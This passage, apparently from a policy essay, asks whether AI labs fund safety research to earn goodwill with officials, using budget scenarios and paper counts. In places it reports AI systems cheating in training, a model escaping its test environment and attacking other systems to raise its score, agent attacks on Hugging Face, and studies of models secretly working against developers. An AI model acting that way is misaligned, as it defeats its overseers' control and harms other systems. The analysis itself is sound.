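These agreements are one of the clearest links between policy and spending on safety. OpenAI wrote that they also supported its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act, a somewhat stronger claim than OpenAI made. California also sued OpenAI around this time, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit was probably not the main reason for the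 agreements, because negotiating with four organisations would have taken time.

Evaluators could also change which research earns goodwill. Apollo will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. This work is closer to long-term oversight research than a test of hacking ability is. If Apollo's reports made such research visible to officials, the research might also earn 3 in goodwill in the budget example. Its value would then be 8, enough to cover a cost of 6. In the case with one team and a cost of 3, the net gain would be 5, and the team would return to this research from the test. Making more research visible might therefore help alignment more than making officials more grateful for the research they already see.

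Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security work shows less than it might seem to. Fortune listed it alongside the company's responses to the break-ins, but Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had temporarily moved the engineers from April onward, months before it disclosed the break-ins. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work by early summer.

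In the same post, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a classifier that stops a model from trying to escape a test. It also reported that, in an experiment, researchers had deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model would break out of its test environment and attack other systems to get a high score. The company's ordinary models did not behave as badly. This alignment research addresses a question raised directly by the summer's incidents, but Anthropic would have had good reason to do it without any interest from officials, because cheating in training also makes the product worse.

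Anthropic later published the detailed analysis of the incidents that it had promised. In it, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. It had since added tests for the problem, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules. The admission is better evidence of serious work than another promise would have been.

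### What companies study and publish

Published papers give a broader view of companies' priorities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety or reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. Adjusted for shared authorship, these papers made up 16 percent of the companies' output and 12 percent of the universities'.

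The companies concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and largely left research on bias to universities. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. The table shows figures for some of these subjects, again adjusted for shared authorship, and its last column gives the number of university papers per company paper.

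| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

A desire to influence policy could explain why the companies emphasize testing before release. Officials have asked repeatedly about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a company can show them test results more easily than it can show how millions of people use its product. But if companies chose research mainly to influence rules, we might expect them to write an unusually large share of the papers on auditing and standards. Their share was about average, although the numbers are too small to prove much.

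Commercial motives explain more of the pattern. Companies wrote nearly as many papers on accuracy as universities did, and customers dislike a product that invents facts. Strauss and colleagues also argue that companies have financial reasons not to study or publicise harms that could damage sales or their treatment by regulators. Research on such harms could therefore lose a company goodwill. In the budget example's terms, a study of whether a chatbot makes lonely users dependent might be worth 4 and cost 3. If publishing it would also cause regulatory trouble costing 2, the company would not do the study.

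Scientific interests and beliefs also motivate alignment research. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the emphasis on alignment to the belief that AI could threaten humanity's existence, though they plainly think alignment receives too much attention. Some important alignment research also came before the companies had much access to policymakers. Anthropic published its work on constitutional AI in 2022, before the first Senate hearing on AI oversight.

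Universities also published little on high-risk uses, which only 6 percent of their papers addressed. Universities don't sell chatbots or negotiate testing agreements, so the desire for sales or goodwill can't fully explain the neglect. Outside researchers seldom have data on how people use commercial models, which makes this work difficult even when they want to do it.

The study probably undercounts some of the research that officials notice most. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports in which companies describe their tests of a new model. They also identified high-risk subjects by searching titles and abstracts for particular words, which would have missed papers that used other terms. Counting papers also doesn't measure spending. Companies appear to have published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind, perhaps because they wanted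 to keep results from competitors.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, and that work led by AI systems used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week and comes from the company, and some valuable safety research needs many people but little computing power. But it measures resources directly, so it is more informative than a promise to invest aggressively.

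Better figures might have helped settle an argument about Anthropic's character that October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that Nathan Calvin, an advocate who had supported SB 1047, criticised the company for spending heavily on speeding up AI research and for dropping its pledge to pause. Dario Amodei replied with a list of choices that had hurt the company, including strict filtering of biological questions, the delay of Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon. These choices are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for its principles, but they don't show whether it spends more on alignment research than it would if no official were watching.

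### Budgets before and after a loss of access

The best test of whether goodwill pays for research would be to observe what a company does when it loses that goodwill. The expected response differs between the cases in the budget example.

| Case | While the company has goodwill | After it loses goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Each project costs 6 | It runs only the test | It drops the test and funds neither project |
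| Each costs 3, with one team | It runs only the test | It moves the team back to long-term research |
| Each costs 3, with two teams | It does both | It continues both |

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in March 2026 came close to testing whether goodwill in Washington was the reason for much of the company's safety work. If it was, Anthropic should have cut back. Instead, it began moving 150 engineers to security the following month. It also froze changes to its main training environments for about a month while staff looked for flaws that encouraged models to cheat, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments.

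This is some evidence against a large effect, but too much else changed at once for it to be conclusive. Anthropic had just developed Mythos, whose hacking abilities made security and alignment more urgent. Its revenue was growing so fast that it could afford to spend more on everything. The company still had reasons to impress courts, European regulators and state legislators, and it may have hoped to regain Washington's goodwill. The Business Times reported in the autumn that tensions with the White House had eased.

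A comparison with another company would deal with some of these problems. Suppose two similar developers each use 4 percent of their research computing power for tests that officials see and 3 percent for long-term alignment research. One then loses its access to officials and cuts its tests to 2 percent, while the other changes neither share. If the first company's long-term research rises to 5 percent, the tests it ran to earn goodwill had been displacing that research. If its long-term research stays at 3 percent, the desire for goodwill had led the company to run tests that it would not otherwise have run.

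A change in what officials want could also help test whether companies do this research to earn goodwill. The executive order of June 2026 made cyberattacks the main subject of federal testing, so a company seeking goodwill should have moved its researchers from biology to hacking. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the next month, which gave companies a strong reason to study hacking regardless of what the government wanted, so a shift toward hacking research could have either cause.

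Internal documents could provide more direct evidence. A budget request that justified a test by its value in a meeting with officials would show that goodwill was a factor in the decision. A rejected request for long-term research might show what the company gave up. California's lawsuit could reveal some documents like these, since the state alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

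Anthropic's figure of 6 percent could start a useful record. The company measured it before disclosing its own break-ins, so a later figure would show whether the share rose afterwards. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to have embedded evaluators monitor such measurements. The evaluators would need to report capability tests separately from long-term alignment research, because the company could move staff from one to the other in pursuit of goodwill without changing the total.
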